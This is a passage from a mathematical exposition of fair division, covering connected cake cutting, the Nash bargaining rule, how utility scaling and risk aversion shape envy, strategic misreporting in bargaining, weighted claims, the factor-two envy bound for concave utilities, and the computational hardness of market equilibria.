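Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that with connected pieces, no rule can be efficient, proportional and resource-monotonic. Suppose Ann values four slices at 6, 0, 1 and 1, and Bob values them at 0, 4, 2 and 2. An efficient and proportional rule must give Ann the first slice and Bob the rest, worth 8 to him. If a fifth slice is added at the right-hand end, worth 6 to Ann and nothing to Bob, proportionality requires Ann to get at least 7, and Bob's value falls from 8 to at most 6.

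They also prove that no efficient and proportional rule can ensure that nobody loses when someone else leaves. In the example with seven slices, such a rule must give slice 7 to Carol and the first five slices to Ann, whose utility is then 7. If Bob leaves, Carol is entitled to half of her total, which is 3.5, so her piece must extend back into slice 4. Ann's utility falls to at most 5, even though she shares the cake with one person fewer.

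Some rules remain available if we accept Weller's weaker form of efficiency. One gives everyone the same percentage of the value they place on the whole cake and makes that percentage as high as possible. It is proportional, and nobody who stays loses when someone leaves, but people can lose when the cake grows. Equalising utilities instead of percentages prevents both losses but is not proportional. For two people, a modified cut and choose is proportional and resource-monotonic when new land appears on the right. Each person marks the point that halves the cake for them, and the person whose mark is further right cuts. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai leave open whether a proportional, resource-monotonic rule with the weaker form of efficiency exists for three or more people.

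### Finding connected divisions

A connected envy-free division exists for any number of people. But *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) cites Stromquist's proof that, with three or more people, no procedure can always find one with finitely many questions. Allowing a little envy makes finite procedures possible, but they may still be slow. *PPAD-Completeness of Contiguous Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Additive Valuations* (2026) shows that the approximate problem is as hard as any in PPAD, a class of problems with no known fast general method.

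Maximising the product over connected divisions is hard too. Arunachaleswaran, Barman and colleagues (2019), in *Fair and Efficient Cake Division with Connected Pieces*, prove that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the maximum in every case. They give a fast algorithm whose result is close to 2-envy-free, meaning that each person values their own piece at least about half as much as any other, and the geometric mean of the utilities is at least about a third of the largest possible.

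They also show that every connected envy-free division achieves at least half of the largest possible geometric mean. With the six slices, the middle cut does much better, achieving a geometric mean of 6 compared with a maximum of 6.36.

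## How the measurement of utility matters

Requiring each person's piece to be connected can lead to envy because it rules out the small transfers that would remove the envy. Even when every transfer is possible, the numbers people attach to their preferences can lead to envy.

Suppose Ann and Bob share only the tank of fuel. Ann's utility is the fraction she receives, and Bob's is the square root of the fraction he receives. If Ann gets *x*, the product of their utilities is $x\sqrt{1-x}$, which is largest when *x* is two thirds. Bob then envies Ann, because her two thirds would be worth 0.816 to him, about 1.41 times the 0.577 he gets from his own third.

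Their preferences give no reason for this, because both rank shares of the tank in the same way. If we squared Bob's numbers, he would still rank every share as before, but the rule would split the tank equally. The table shows what happens when we write the same ranking in other ways:

| Ann's utility for a fraction *x* | Bob's utility for a fraction *x* | Ann's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|
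| *x* | *x* | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *x* | 10*x* | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *x* | √*x* | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| √*x* | √*x* | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *x* | 0.2 + *x* | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| *x* | 1 + *x* | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying a person's utility by ten doesn't change the Nash allocation, but taking its square root can, because the rule responds to proportional gains. Doubling Ann's fuel doubles her utility, but if Bob's utility is the square root of his fuel, doubling his fuel multiplies his utility by only about 1.41. Nash's solution therefore uses more than each person's ranking of the outcomes. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* points out that if only rankings counted, two people who both want more cake could get different amounts only if they would fare differently without an agreement.

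### Exponents act like budgets

A utility is *homogeneous of degree r* if multiplying the bundle by $\lambda$ multiplies its value by $\lambda^r$. Ann's utility has degree 1 and Bob's has degree 1/2. In general, suppose that person *i* has convex preferences and a utility $u_i$ of degree $r_i$. Then $\hat u_i = u_i^{1/r_i}$ ranks bundles in the same way and has degree one. It is also concave, as every non-negative utility of degree one is when preferences are convex. Since $\log u_i = r_i \log \hat u_i$, the Nash rule maximises

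$$\sum_i r_i \log \hat u_i.$$

This is the Eisenberg–Gale objective with a budget of $r_i$ for person *i*, so the rule gives each person what they would buy with $r_i$ tokens. In the example, Ann has one token, Bob has half a token, and the tank costs 1.5 tokens.

The same thing happens with several goods. In the example from Hervés-Beloso and colleagues, the original utilities had degrees 2 and 3, and we took roots to bring both down to degree 1. Without the roots, the Nash rule gives each person half the day on the machine, but it gives the first person only a third of the tank and the second person two thirds. The first person envies the second, who has more fuel and the same machine time.

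Mehta's guarantee for unequal budgets limits the envy. Person *i* values *k*'s bundle, in degree-one units, at no more than $r_k/r_i$ times their own. In the original units, this becomes

$$u_i(x_k) \le \left(\frac{r_k}{r_i}\right)^{r_i} u_i(x_i).$$

Concave utilities have degrees of at most 1, so the factor is never more than $e^{1/e}$, or about 1.44. Bob's square-root utility comes close to this maximum. But a small factor can accompany a very unequal division, because the factor depends on the same utility numbers that caused the envy. If Bob's exponent were 1/10, he would get an eleventh of the tank and Ann ten times as much, yet he would value her share at only 1.26 times his own.

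We can avoid the problem by always using the version with degree one. Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that any two such utilities for the same preferences differ only by a constant multiple. If a person considers a bundle exactly as good as some fraction of the whole stock, a utility of degree one must assign the bundle that fraction of the stock's value, so the only number left to choose is the value of the stock. That choice does not affect the Nash rule, so with these utilities the rule depends only on rankings.

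### Attitudes to risk

In bargaining theory, Bob's square root describes his attitude to risk. Nash's utilities represent choices between lotteries, and each person prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Bob considers a quarter of the tank for certain as good as a coin toss for all of it, since the square root of a quarter is a half, so he is *risk-averse*. Ann is *risk-neutral* because she would need half the tank for certain to consider it as good as the coin toss. Multiplying a utility by a positive number or adding a constant does not change such choices, but taking a square root does.

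Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses the same numbers for a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country. They must agree on a tariff between 0 and 1 that the country will charge on imports from the Union. If both sides are risk-neutral, the Nash rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the country's utility is the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to 1/3.

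Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981, and *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs 2002) describes it. A person bargaining under the Nash rule does better if their opponent is replaced by someone with the same preferences over riskless outcomes but a more concave utility. The three also proved this for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which is the egalitarian rule when two people share a common stock. Nielsen extended the finding to larger groups in 1984. These theorems show who gains but don't address envy. However, *Divide the Dollar and Conquer More* cites a result by Roth that when two people share a single good, the more risk-averse one gets less than half. That person must therefore envy the other.

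Suppose Ann can hold out for a little more fuel, $\varepsilon$, at the risk that negotiations break down and she gets nothing. The extra fuel is worth $\varepsilon u'(x)$ to her, and she stands to lose $u(x)$, so the largest risk she will accept is about $\varepsilon u'(x)/u(x)$. Under the Nash rule, the fuel is divided so that both people would accept the same risk. At an equal split, Ann would accept a 2% risk of breakdown for another 1% of the tank, but Bob would accept only 1%. When Ann gets two thirds and Bob gets one third, both would accept 1.5%.

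This calculation uses only gambles that could end in breakdown. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, prove that for any bargainer there is another who gets more from every opponent despite being more averse to every gamble except those that might end in breakdown or a similarly bad outcome. They therefore argue that the usual link between risk aversion and weak bargaining is fragile.

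It can also reverse when the agreement is itself a gamble, as Roth and Rothblum (1982) showed in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*. Suppose Bob owns a canister of fuel, and a supplier will add a second one if he and Ann agree on a lottery whose winner takes both. Without an agreement, Bob keeps his canister and Ann has nothing. If Bob is risk-neutral, the Nash rule gives Ann a 25% chance of winning. If his utility is the square root of the number of canisters, her chance falls to about 15%. A risk-averse Bob needs better odds to benefit from the agreement because he could lose the canister he already has. Uncertainty about an opponent's attitude to risk can matter too. In a war of attrition with this uncertainty, studied by the economist Osborne, someone may want to seem more risk-averse than they are.

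Kıbrıs notes that a bargaining rule can be read as a prediction of what negotiators will agree on, as Nash intended, or as advice to an arbitrator. The prediction that Ann will get two thirds is plausible, because Bob has more to fear from a breakdown in negotiations. But an arbitrator dividing a common stock between people with equal claims need not worry about a breakdown, and it is hard to see why Bob should get less fuel because he dislikes gambling.

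### Lying about the curve

Bob can also get half the tank instead of a third by claiming to be risk-neutral.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of Preferences and the Nash Theory of Bargaining*, studied this kind of lie. According to Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, their result covers two people who share one divisible good and may report only concave utilities. Each does best by reporting a linear utility, whatever the other reports, and when both do so they split the good equally.

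The reason is that reporting a lower ratio $u'(x)/u(x)$ can only reduce a person's share. For a concave utility that is zero at *x* = 0, this ratio is at most 1/*x*, and a linear utility reaches that limit at every *x*. In this case, there is no envy when people lie about their utilities, though there would have been if they had reported them honestly.

Kannai had already shown in 1977 that when two people share several goods and their rankings are known, each does best by reporting the least concave utility that fits their ranking. Reports must be concave, so they cannot suggest a love of risk. If preferences are homothetic, the least concave utility is homogeneous of degree one, and these reports lead to an equal-income equilibrium. In Gómez's two-good example, one person's utility is the square root of the product of the two amounts and the other's is the fourth root of that product. Honest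 reports give the first person two thirds of both goods and the second one third. With the best reports, each gets half.

The restriction to concave reports is essential. Gómez lets people report other utilities, and gives everything to the winner of a coin toss if the reported utilities do not produce a convex set of possible outcomes. Ann can then claim that her utility is the square of her fraction. Bob's best reply is to claim $2y - y^2$ for a fraction *y*, which gets him 29% of the tank and a true utility of 0.54, slightly better than the 0.5 he would expect from the coin toss. In the fuel example, any division that gives Bob between a quarter and half of the tank can result from reports that neither person wants to change, and whoever commits to a report first has an advantage.

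If rankings are private too, people can lie about which goods they want. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved that any equal-income equilibrium for two people's true utilities can still result from reports that neither wants to change, provided nobody can buy more of a good than exists. In the earlier example where both mainly want fuel, Ann and Bob can both report the equilibrium prices, 1.5 for the tank and 0.5 for the day, as their values. The Nash rule always gives Bob at least half of his reported total, so Ann can get only bundles costing at most one token, whatever she reports. The best of these for her is the two thirds of a tank she would have bought in the market. Many divisions tie for the largest product, and Sobel's tie-breaking rules allow the two to settle on this one.

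Kıbrıs (2002) extends the converse to larger groups. If people report linear utilities and none of them wants to change their own report, the result is an equal-income equilibrium for their true preferences. With more than two people, this requires that everyone prefer any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks a good. But people may also settle on nonlinear reports, and the result can then be different.

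### Where zero lies

In the last row of the table, Bob's utility is 1 plus his fraction of the tank. His preferences are the same as Ann's, even over lotteries. But the product of their utilities, *x*(2 − *x*), rises until Ann has the whole tank. Bob then has a utility of 1 and would have 2 with her share, so he envies her.

Nash's original solution does not have this problem. It maximises the product of gains over the disagreement point,

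$$\prod_i (u_i - d_i),$$

where $d_i$ is person *i*'s utility if the negotiations fail. Adding 1 to all of Bob's utilities also adds 1 to $d_i$, so his gains stay the same. If failure would leave both people without fuel, subtracting 1 from Bob's utility restores the equal split. Garg and colleagues assume from the start that an empty bundle is worth zero. Any utility of degree one meets this condition, because doubling an empty bundle changes nothing and so its value must equal twice itself.

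The choice of disagreement point also affects whether the result is envy-free. If Bob could keep a third of the tank when negotiations failed, maximising the product of gains would give him two thirds, and Ann would envy him.

The starting point can also move during negotiations. *Divide the Dollar and Conquer More* considers people who divide a single good in several rounds and measure their gains in each round from what they have already secured. Suppose Ann is risk-neutral, Bob has the square-root utility, and they divide half the tank at a time. Bob gets a sixth of the tank in the first round. He gets about 23% of the tank in the second, because he already has some fuel and so has less to fear from a breakdown. His total is 39%, compared with 33% if they divide the whole tank at once. More rounds bring his total closer to half, but never above it.

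### People who arrive with unequal wealth

The extra 1 in Bob's utility could stand for a full tank that he already owns. The Nash rule then gives the new tank to Ann, so each has one. Bob would prefer Ann's share of the new fuel, so he envies her if we count only that, but not if we count everything they own. If the aim is to reduce inequality, counting the tank he already owns may be the right choice.

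Miller, Advani and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Fair Division*, do this on purpose. They have in mind networks of neighbours who share supplies after a disaster and know better than a central agency who has lost most. Each person has an *endowment* $e_i$, an amount of utility that they keep whatever happens, and Nash welfare becomes

$$\sum_i \log(e_i + u_i).$$

Their test of fairness is one-sided: nobody may envy the share of a person with a larger endowment. Richer people may envy poorer ones.

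Miller and colleagues study indivisible goods, but the argument about small transfers shows what this objective guarantees for divisible goods and linear utilities. Replacing $u_i$ with $e_i + u_i$ in the transfer condition and adding up over *k*'s bundle gives

$$\frac{u_i(x_k)}{e_i + u_i} \le \frac{u_k}{e_k + u_k}.$$

So *i* does not envy *k* if $e_i/u_i$ is no larger than $e_k/u_k$. A person with no endowment never envies anyone. But someone with a small endowment may envy someone with a larger one who values the goods much more. If Ann has an endowment of 1 and values the tank at 1, while Bob has an endowment of 2 and values the tank at 10, Bob gets nine tenths of the fuel and Ann envies him. The result again depends on the units of utility. Multiplying Bob's value for the tank by ten leaves the division unchanged only if we also multiply his endowment by ten.

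### Unequal claims

Sometimes people should receive different amounts. *Whoever Said Money Won't Solve All Your Problems?* (2025) gives the example of partners who dissolve a business in which they hold different numbers of shares. If person *i* has a claim of size $w_i$, *weighted Nash welfare* is

$$\prod_i u_i^{w_i}.$$

In bargaining theory, the weights represent bargaining power. As Kıbrıs (2008) notes, the weighted rules satisfy all of Nash's conditions except symmetry.

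An allocation is *weighted envy-free* if, for every two people *i* and *k*,

$$\frac{u_i(x_i)}{w_i} \ge \frac{u_i(x_k)}{w_k}.$$

Someone with one share in the business may therefore value the bundle of a partner with two shares at up to twice their own.

With linear utilities, maximising weighted Nash welfare always gives a weighted envy-free allocation. This is Mehta's guarantee with claims in place of budgets, and the earlier proof without prices needs only one change: we multiply each person's rate for a good by their weight. If person *k* holds some of good *g*, the transfer condition becomes

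$$\frac{w_i v_{ig}}{u_i(x_i)} \le \frac{w_k v_{kg}}{u_k(x_k)}.$$

Adding up over *k*'s bundle as before gives

$$\frac{w_i\,u_i(x_k)}{u_i(x_i)} \le \frac{w_k\,u_k(x_k)}{u_k(x_k)} = w_k,$$

which rearranges to the definition. *Best of Both Worlds: Agents with Entitlements* (2022) obtains the same transfer condition for any sum of increasing functions of people's utilities, and shows that the weighted rule also passes a weighted version of the group fairness test.

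Adding up over everyone's bundles shows that each person receives at least their weighted share of the value they place on all the goods. *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation* (2019) calls this *weighted proportionality*. A partner with two of the three shares in a business therefore gets at least two thirds of what the business is worth to them.

When the weights are whole numbers, we can treat a partner with two shares as two identical people who pool what they receive. If Ann has two shares, Bob has one, and both mainly want fuel, the ordinary Nash rule applied to two Anns and one Bob gives each Ann four ninths of the tank. Together they get eight ninths, the same amount Ann got earlier with two tokens. Bob values what each Ann gets exactly as much as what he gets, so he envies neither.

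A partner's effective budget is their weight multiplied by the degree of their utility. A partner with two shares and a utility of degree 1/2 has the same effective budget as a partner with one share and a linear utility, so the rule would split a single good equally between them. The guarantee for unequal claims therefore requires everyone's utility to have degree one before we apply the weights.

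## Diminishing returns: envy returns, up to a factor of two

Bob received less fuel only because we wrote his utility with a square root, and rewriting it with degree one gave him an equal share. We can't fix the problem this way when people's priorities change as they get more.

Suppose Bob has a pump that burns a quarter of a tank, and he has no other use for fuel. He values fuel at 8 per tank up to that quarter and at nothing beyond it. He also values machine time, at 1 for the whole day, so his utility is

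$$u_{\text{Bob}} = \min(8\,x_{\text{tank}},\,2) + x_{\text{day}}.$$

Half a tank is worth 2 to him, and so is an eighth of a tank with the whole day. If we halve both bundles, the first is still worth 2 but the second is worth only 1. A utility that is homogeneous of degree one would have to value the halved bundles equally, so no such utility fits his preferences. His utility is still concave, because extra fuel never becomes more valuable to him.

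Ann's utility is linear, with the tank worth 4 and the day worth 5. The Nash rule gives Bob his quarter of the tank and Ann everything else, so his utility is 2 and hers is 8. Ann's share would be worth 3 to Bob, so he envies her.

### Budget left unspent

The shadow prices are 0.5 for the tank and 0.625 for the day, which are Ann's values divided by her utility. Her bundle costs exactly one token at these prices, but Bob's costs only an eighth of a token. In a market he would spend the rest on machine time. He could afford 1.4 days of it, but Ann has already bought the only day there is, so these are not equilibrium prices. An equal-income equilibrium needs higher ones:

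| | Nash rule | Equal-income equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the tank | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Price of the day | 0.625 | 1.11 |
| Ann's share | 3/4 of the tank, the whole day | 3/4 of the tank, 3/10 of the day |
| Bob's share | 1/4 of the tank | 1/4 of the tank, 7/10 of the day |
| Ann's utility | 8 | 4.5 |
| Bob's utility | 2 | 2.7 |
| Value to Bob of Ann's share | 3 | 2.3 |
| Product of utilities | 16 | 12.15 |

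Under the Nash rule, Bob gets machine time only if it raises his utility by a larger percentage than it lowers Ann's. Moving 1% of the day to him would raise his utility by 0.5% and lower hers by 0.625%. In a market, Bob's purchases don't depend on that comparison. His tokens are useless except for buying goods, so he buys machine time even when each token adds little to his utility.

A person's spending at the shadow prices depends on how their utility responds when their whole bundle is scaled up or down. If 1% more of everything in the bundle would raise their utility by 0.4%, the bundle costs 0.4 tokens. When utilities are homogeneous of degree one, the response is always 1%, so everyone spends one token. At a kink, utility responds differently to an increase than to a decrease, and the cost lies between the two corresponding amounts. For example, 1% less fuel would lower Bob's utility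 by 1% but 1% more would not raise it, so his bundle costs between zero and one token, in this case an eighth.

In the earlier proof for utilities with kinks, the envious person receives a small slice of the envied bundle. Here, 1% of Ann's share would raise Bob's utility by only 0.5%, even though the whole share is worth one and a half times as much to him as his own. Most of its value to him comes from fuel for the pump, and he already has that fuel.

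### Caps on the total

A cap on a person's total utility doesn't have this effect. Suppose Bob's utility is linear up to some limit and then stays there. If he reaches the limit, no other share could be better for him. If he doesn't, his utility scales with his bundle as a linear utility would, so he spends his whole token and envies nobody.

*Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare* (2016) proves that the Eisenberg–Gale programme still gives equilibrium prices in this case, because each buyer either spends everything or reaches the limit. According to Garg, Hoefer and Mehlhorn, in *Satiation in Fisher Markets and Approximation of Nash Social Welfare*, buyers spend only as much as they need to reach the limit and get the rest of their money back, and an equilibrium always exists. If each good has its own cap, Bob can have enough fuel and still want machine time.

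### The factor-two theorem

Garg and colleagues prove that the Nash rule is 2-envy-free for all concave utilities: each person values their own share at least half as highly as any other person's. They also bound how much better anyone could do by shopping at the shadow prices. Write

$$s_i = \sum_g p_g\,x_{ig}$$

for the cost of person *i*'s share. Then $s_i$ is at most 1, and every bundle *y* that costs at most one token satisfies

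$$u_i(y) \le (2 - s_i)\,u_i(x_i).$$

The proof assumes that utilities are concave and never negative, and that more of a good never does harm. It needs a substitute for the derivative that also works at kinks. At any point on a concave function we can place a flat surface that touches the function there and lies nowhere below it. The slopes of this surface are called a *supergradient*. If we write them as $d_{ig}$, then for every bundle *y*

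$$u_i(y) \le u_i(x_i) + \sum_g d_{ig}\,(y_g - x_{ig}).$$

At a kink there are many such surfaces. Because the Nash allocation solves the Eisenberg–Gale programme, at least one of them satisfies the same condition that we had for linear utilities:

$$\frac{d_{ig}}{u_i(x_i)} \le p_g \quad \text{for every good } g, \text{ with equality if } x_{ig} > 0.$$

We can therefore replace slopes by prices. The sum of $d_{ig}\,y_g$ is at most $u_i(x_i)$ times the cost of *y*, and the sum of $d_{ig}\,x_{ig}$ is exactly $u_i(x_i)$ times $s_i$. Substituting both gives

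$$u_i(y) \le \Big(1 + \sum_g p_g\,y_g - s_i\Big)\,u_i(x_i).$$

Everything else follows from choosing *y*. The empty bundle costs nothing and has a utility of at least zero, so $1 - s_i$ cannot be negative, and nobody spends more than one token. If *y* costs at most one token, the bracket is at most $2 - s_i$, which is the bound above. Finally, let *y* be the share of another person *k*:

$$u_i(x_k) \le (1 + s_k - s_i)\,u_i(x_i).$$

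Since $s_k$ is at most 1 and $s_i$ is at least 0, the factor is at most 2.

This last inequality is more informative than the headline result. People can envy only those whose shares cost more than their own, so two people never envy each other, and whoever has the most expensive share envies nobody. Anyone with a linear utility spends a full token and so envies nobody, however strongly other people's returns diminish. In the example, Ann envies nobody. Bob spends an eighth of a token, so his bound is 1.875, and his actual ratio is 1.5.

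To see where the 2 comes from, let *y* be Bob's and Ann's shares combined. The bracket becomes one plus the cost of Ann's share, so adding her share to his could at most double his utility. With a utility of degree one, a share is worth no more on its own than as an addition to another share, which is why the envy disappears. With diminishing returns, a share may be worth much more on its own. Ann's share is worth 3 to Bob by itself but would add only 1 to his current utility.

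The theorem can also be used when the stock isn't fixed in advance. *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (2025) applies it to a matching problem in which the supplies can vary within limits. The best allocation in that problem is also the best one for the particular supplies it uses, so the bound for fixed supplies still holds.

### Why two cannot be improved

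Suppose Ann and Bob share only the tank. Ann's utility is the fraction she gets. Bob's utility rises with a slope of 10 over his first tenth of the tank, reaching 1, and with a slope of 10/9 after that.

The Nash rule gives Ann nine tenths and Bob one tenth. If we moved a little more fuel to Bob, his utility of 1 would grow at a proportional rate of 10/9, and Ann's utility of 0.9 would shrink at a proportional rate of 1/0.9, which is also 10/9, so the product would not increase. Moving fuel the other way would reduce Bob's utility proportionally far more than it raised Ann's. The tank costs 10/9 tokens, and Bob spends a ninth of a token. Ann's nine tenths would be worth 1 + 0.8 × 10/9, or about 1.89, to him, which is exactly 2 minus what he spends.

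We can replace 10 by any steepness *a* of at least 2, with a slope of *a* up to the fraction 1/*a* and a slope of *a*/(*a* − 1) after it. The rule then gives Bob 1/*a* of the tank, he spends 1/(*a* − 1) tokens, and he values Ann's share at 2 − 1/(*a* − 1) times his own:

| Steepness *a* | Later slope | Bob's share of the tank | Tokens Bob spends | Ann's share relative to Bob's own, in his view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
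| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10/9 | 1/10 | 1/9 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 100/99 | 1/100 | 1/99 | 1.99 |

Garg and colleagues give this example with a later slope of (*a* − 1)/(*a* − 2), which is slightly too steep. For *a* = 10 that slope is 9/8, and the product is largest when Bob gets 10.6% of the tank instead of 10%. The ratio is then 1.88 and still approaches 2 as *a* grows, so their conclusion holds.

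As *a* grows, Bob's utility approaches 1 plus his fraction of the tank. This limit is the earlier case in which Ann gets all the fuel and the ratio is exactly 2. As with the square root, the division can be very unequal even when the ratio is small. In the last row of the table, Ann has 99 times as much fuel as Bob.

The same inequality limits how much worse the Nash rule can be for anyone than an equal split. The whole stock costs what everyone spends in total, so nobody values it at more than *n* times their own share, and the Nash rule remains proportional. But proportionality is a weak requirement with diminishing returns, because 1/*n* of every good is usually worth more than 1/*n* of the total value. Bob with his pump gets 2 out of a possible 3, but half of everything would have given him 2.5. An equal split costs the average of what people spend, so nobody values it at more than 2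 − 1/*n* times what the Nash rule gives them. With two people, nobody would gain more than 50% from an equal split.

### Half of the best equilibrium

Bob also does worse than in the market, where his utility would be 2.7 instead of 2. To compare the two in general, Garg and colleagues return to demand without a budget, in which people maximise the logarithm of their utility minus the cost of the bundle. A utility is *Gale-substitutes* if, whenever the prices of some goods rise while the others stay the same, the person still has a best choice with at least as much of every good whose price hasn't changed. If fuel becomes more expensive, they may want more machine time but never have to want less. Economists have long used the analogous condition for demand with a fixed budget, which they call weak gross substitutes.

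All separable concave utilities satisfy the condition. These utilities, like Bob's, add up over goods, with constant or diminishing returns to each. The condition also holds for a broader class that Garg and colleagues define by sending goods through a network, with limits and losses along the way.

If everyone's utility is Gale-substitutes, each person gets at least half as much utility from the Nash rule as in their own favourite equal-income equilibrium. We can see this from the prices in Bob's case. Both goods are cheaper at the shadow prices than in equilibrium, and his equilibrium bundle would cost 0.56 tokens instead of one. He could have afforded that bundle, so the factor-two theorem applies to it.

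A half is the best possible guarantee. Suppose Bob shares a tank with nine people whose utilities are linear. The first thousandth of the tank is worth 1 to him, and anything beyond that adds utility at a rate of 9 per full tank. The Nash rule gives him only a thousandth, so his utility is 1. In equilibrium everyone gets a tenth of the tank, since there is nothing else to buy, and his utility is 1.89. With more people and a suitable later slope, the ratio of his equilibrium utility to his Nash utility can be made arbitrarily close to 2.

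Without the substitutes condition, a person can lose much more. In this example there are thirty people:

- Ann uses only fuel, and her utility is the fraction of the tank she gets.
- Nine drivers need fuel and machine time in equal fractions.
- Twenty others use only machine time. Each values the first 1/80 of a day at 1 and any more at 8 per day.

Under the Nash rule, each of the twenty stops at 1/80 of a day, which leaves the drivers three quarters of the day. The drivers want three quarters of the tank to match, so Ann gets the remaining quarter. In a market, the twenty spend all their tokens on machine time, and its price rises from 8 to about 28.6. Each driver can then afford only a thirtieth of each good. Because the drivers need less fuel, its price falls from 4 to about 1.4, and Ann gets 70% of the tank.

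Ann does not want machine time, but she would be 2.8 times as well off in equilibrium, because a higher price for machine time reduces the drivers' demand for fuel. This does not contradict the factor-two theorem, which requires only concavity, and Ann envies nobody under the Nash rule.

### Many equilibria, one Nash outcome

The guarantee of half is stronger than it may seem, because it gives every agent at least half the utility of their own favourite equilibrium, all in the same allocation. With these utilities there may be many equilibria, and possibly none comes close to giving every agent that much.

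Suppose ten people share the tank and the day. Ann again uses only fuel. Each of the other nine values fuel at 1 per tank and can use up to a ninth of the day, a share that is also worth 1 to them. Any price for the day from 0 to 9 tokens gives an equilibrium, in which the nine each buy a ninth of the day and spend any tokens they have left on fuel. If the day is free, all ten people spend their tokens on fuel, and Ann gets a tenth of the tank. If the day costs 9 tokens, the nine have nothing left for fuel, and Ann gets the whole tank.

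Garg and colleagues show that one person's utility can differ between equilibria by a factor of order *n*. The factor cannot exceed *n*, because an equal split is always affordable and worth at least 1/*n* as much to each person as the whole stock. The Nash rule, by contrast, gives each person the same utility in every allocation it might select. The earlier argument for this used only concavity, so it still applies. In this example, the rule gives Ann the whole tank and the others a utility of 1 each, compared with 1.1 in the equilibrium they like best.

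Garg and colleagues prove that for all concave utilities, every equal-income equilibrium achieves at least $(1/e)^{1/e}$, or about 69%, of the largest possible Nash welfare, measured as the geometric mean of utilities. The bound comes from pricing the bundles that people would get from the Nash rule at the equilibrium prices. As with utilities of degree one, a bundle that costs *c* > 1 tokens is at most *c* times as good as the person's equilibrium bundle. A bundle that costs less than one token is still no better than the equilibrium bundle, but unlike with utilities of degree one, it may be just as good.

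The bundles cost at most *n* tokens in total, so the product grows most if a fraction *t* of the people get bundles costing 1/*t* tokens each, while the others get bundles that cost nothing and lose no utility. The geometric mean then rises by a factor of $(1/t)^t$, which reaches its maximum of about 1.44 at *t* = 1/*e*.

An example with three people comes very close to the limit. They share a tank, but two of them gain almost nothing beyond the first few drops. In equilibrium each gets a third of the tank. The Nash rule gives nearly all of it to the third person, whose utility almost triples while the other two lose almost nothing. The geometric mean rises by a factor of nearly the cube root of 3, which is also about 1.44.

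So the equilibrium prevents envy here by giving two people fuel they barely want. Whether that is fairer depends on whether we think equal claims to the tank are claims to fuel or to what people can do with it. For the same reason, the envy under the Nash rule is weak, in the sense that each of the two would only slightly prefer the full tank to their own share.

### Why not simply find an equilibrium?

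An equal-income equilibrium would remove all the envy. But when returns diminish, nobody knows a fast way to find one in general.

Computer scientists describe this difficulty using the class PPAD, which also came up in the discussion of connected pieces of cake. Many well-known hard problems ask whether a solution exists, but here an equilibrium always exists under standard conditions, and the difficulty is in finding it. PPAD is based on a network of arrows in which each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. We are given the start of one path and a quick way to find any point's neighbours. That path must end somewhere, but the network may have exponentially many points, so following the path to its end could take impractically long.

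PPAD is the class of problems that we can translate into a search for such an end. A problem is *PPAD-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class, including finding an equilibrium of a two-player game. Most researchers doubt that such algorithms exist, but nobody has proved that they don't.

*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) traces how this method spread from games to markets. Chen and Teng proved in *Spending is not Easier than Trading* (2009) that finding an equilibrium in markets where people arrive with budgets is as hard as any problem in PPAD, when utilities add up over goods and the graph of each good's value is made of straight segments with falling slopes. Vazirani and Yannakakis proved the same result independently.

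Those results left open whether equal budgets make the problem easier. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) show in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* that they do not. Their hardness results, the first they know of for equal incomes with divisible goods, hold even when every good has a linear value up to a cap, as fuel does for Bob. The problem stays hard even if supply and demand may differ, as long as the gap is less than a ninth of each good.

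The Nash rule avoids this difficulty, because maximising the product of utilities remains a convex problem whenever the utilities are concave. By the factor-two theorem, the result is an approximate equilibrium in which all the goods are allocated and everyone's bundle is at least half as good as the best they could afford.

Could a fast algorithm guarantee 90% or 99% instead of half? Deligkas and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-hard if the permitted shortfall from 100% shrinks as the market grows. They also show that guaranteeing some fixed percentage below 100 is PPAD-hard if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true. The conjecture, which is unproved, is that finding an approximate solution to a large system of simple arithmetic constraints remains hard even if the solution may violate a small fixed fraction of them.

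They also prove a converse, that showing this kind of hardness for a broad class of markets that includes theirs would prove the conjecture. The conjecture was still unproved in October 2026, when *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) relied on it for a related market with limits on the size of each bundle. In that market, a fast algorithm finds an exact equilibrium if each buyer has the same two slopes for every good, but with three slopes, finding even a close approximation is PPAD-hard.

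### Increasing returns

The factor-of-two bound depends on utilities being concave. Suppose Ann's utility is the sixth power of her fraction of the tank, so that each extra litre is worth more to her than the one before, while Bob's is linear. The product of their utilities is largest when Ann has six sevenths of the fuel, and Bob then values her share at six times his own. Raising the power increases this ratio without limit.

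Increasing returns are common when people need a minimum amount of a good. In *Fair Allocation of Divisible Goods under Non-Linear Valuations*, Aziz, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of a community group that needs at least half a hall to hold a dinner and gains nothing from more space until it has the whole hall and can use the sound system. They study people who get a good's full value once they have a threshold amount of it and no value below that. Even checking whether an efficient and envy-free allocation exists is then NP-hard with three or more goods, but they give a fast test for a single good.

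## Limits on what each person may receive

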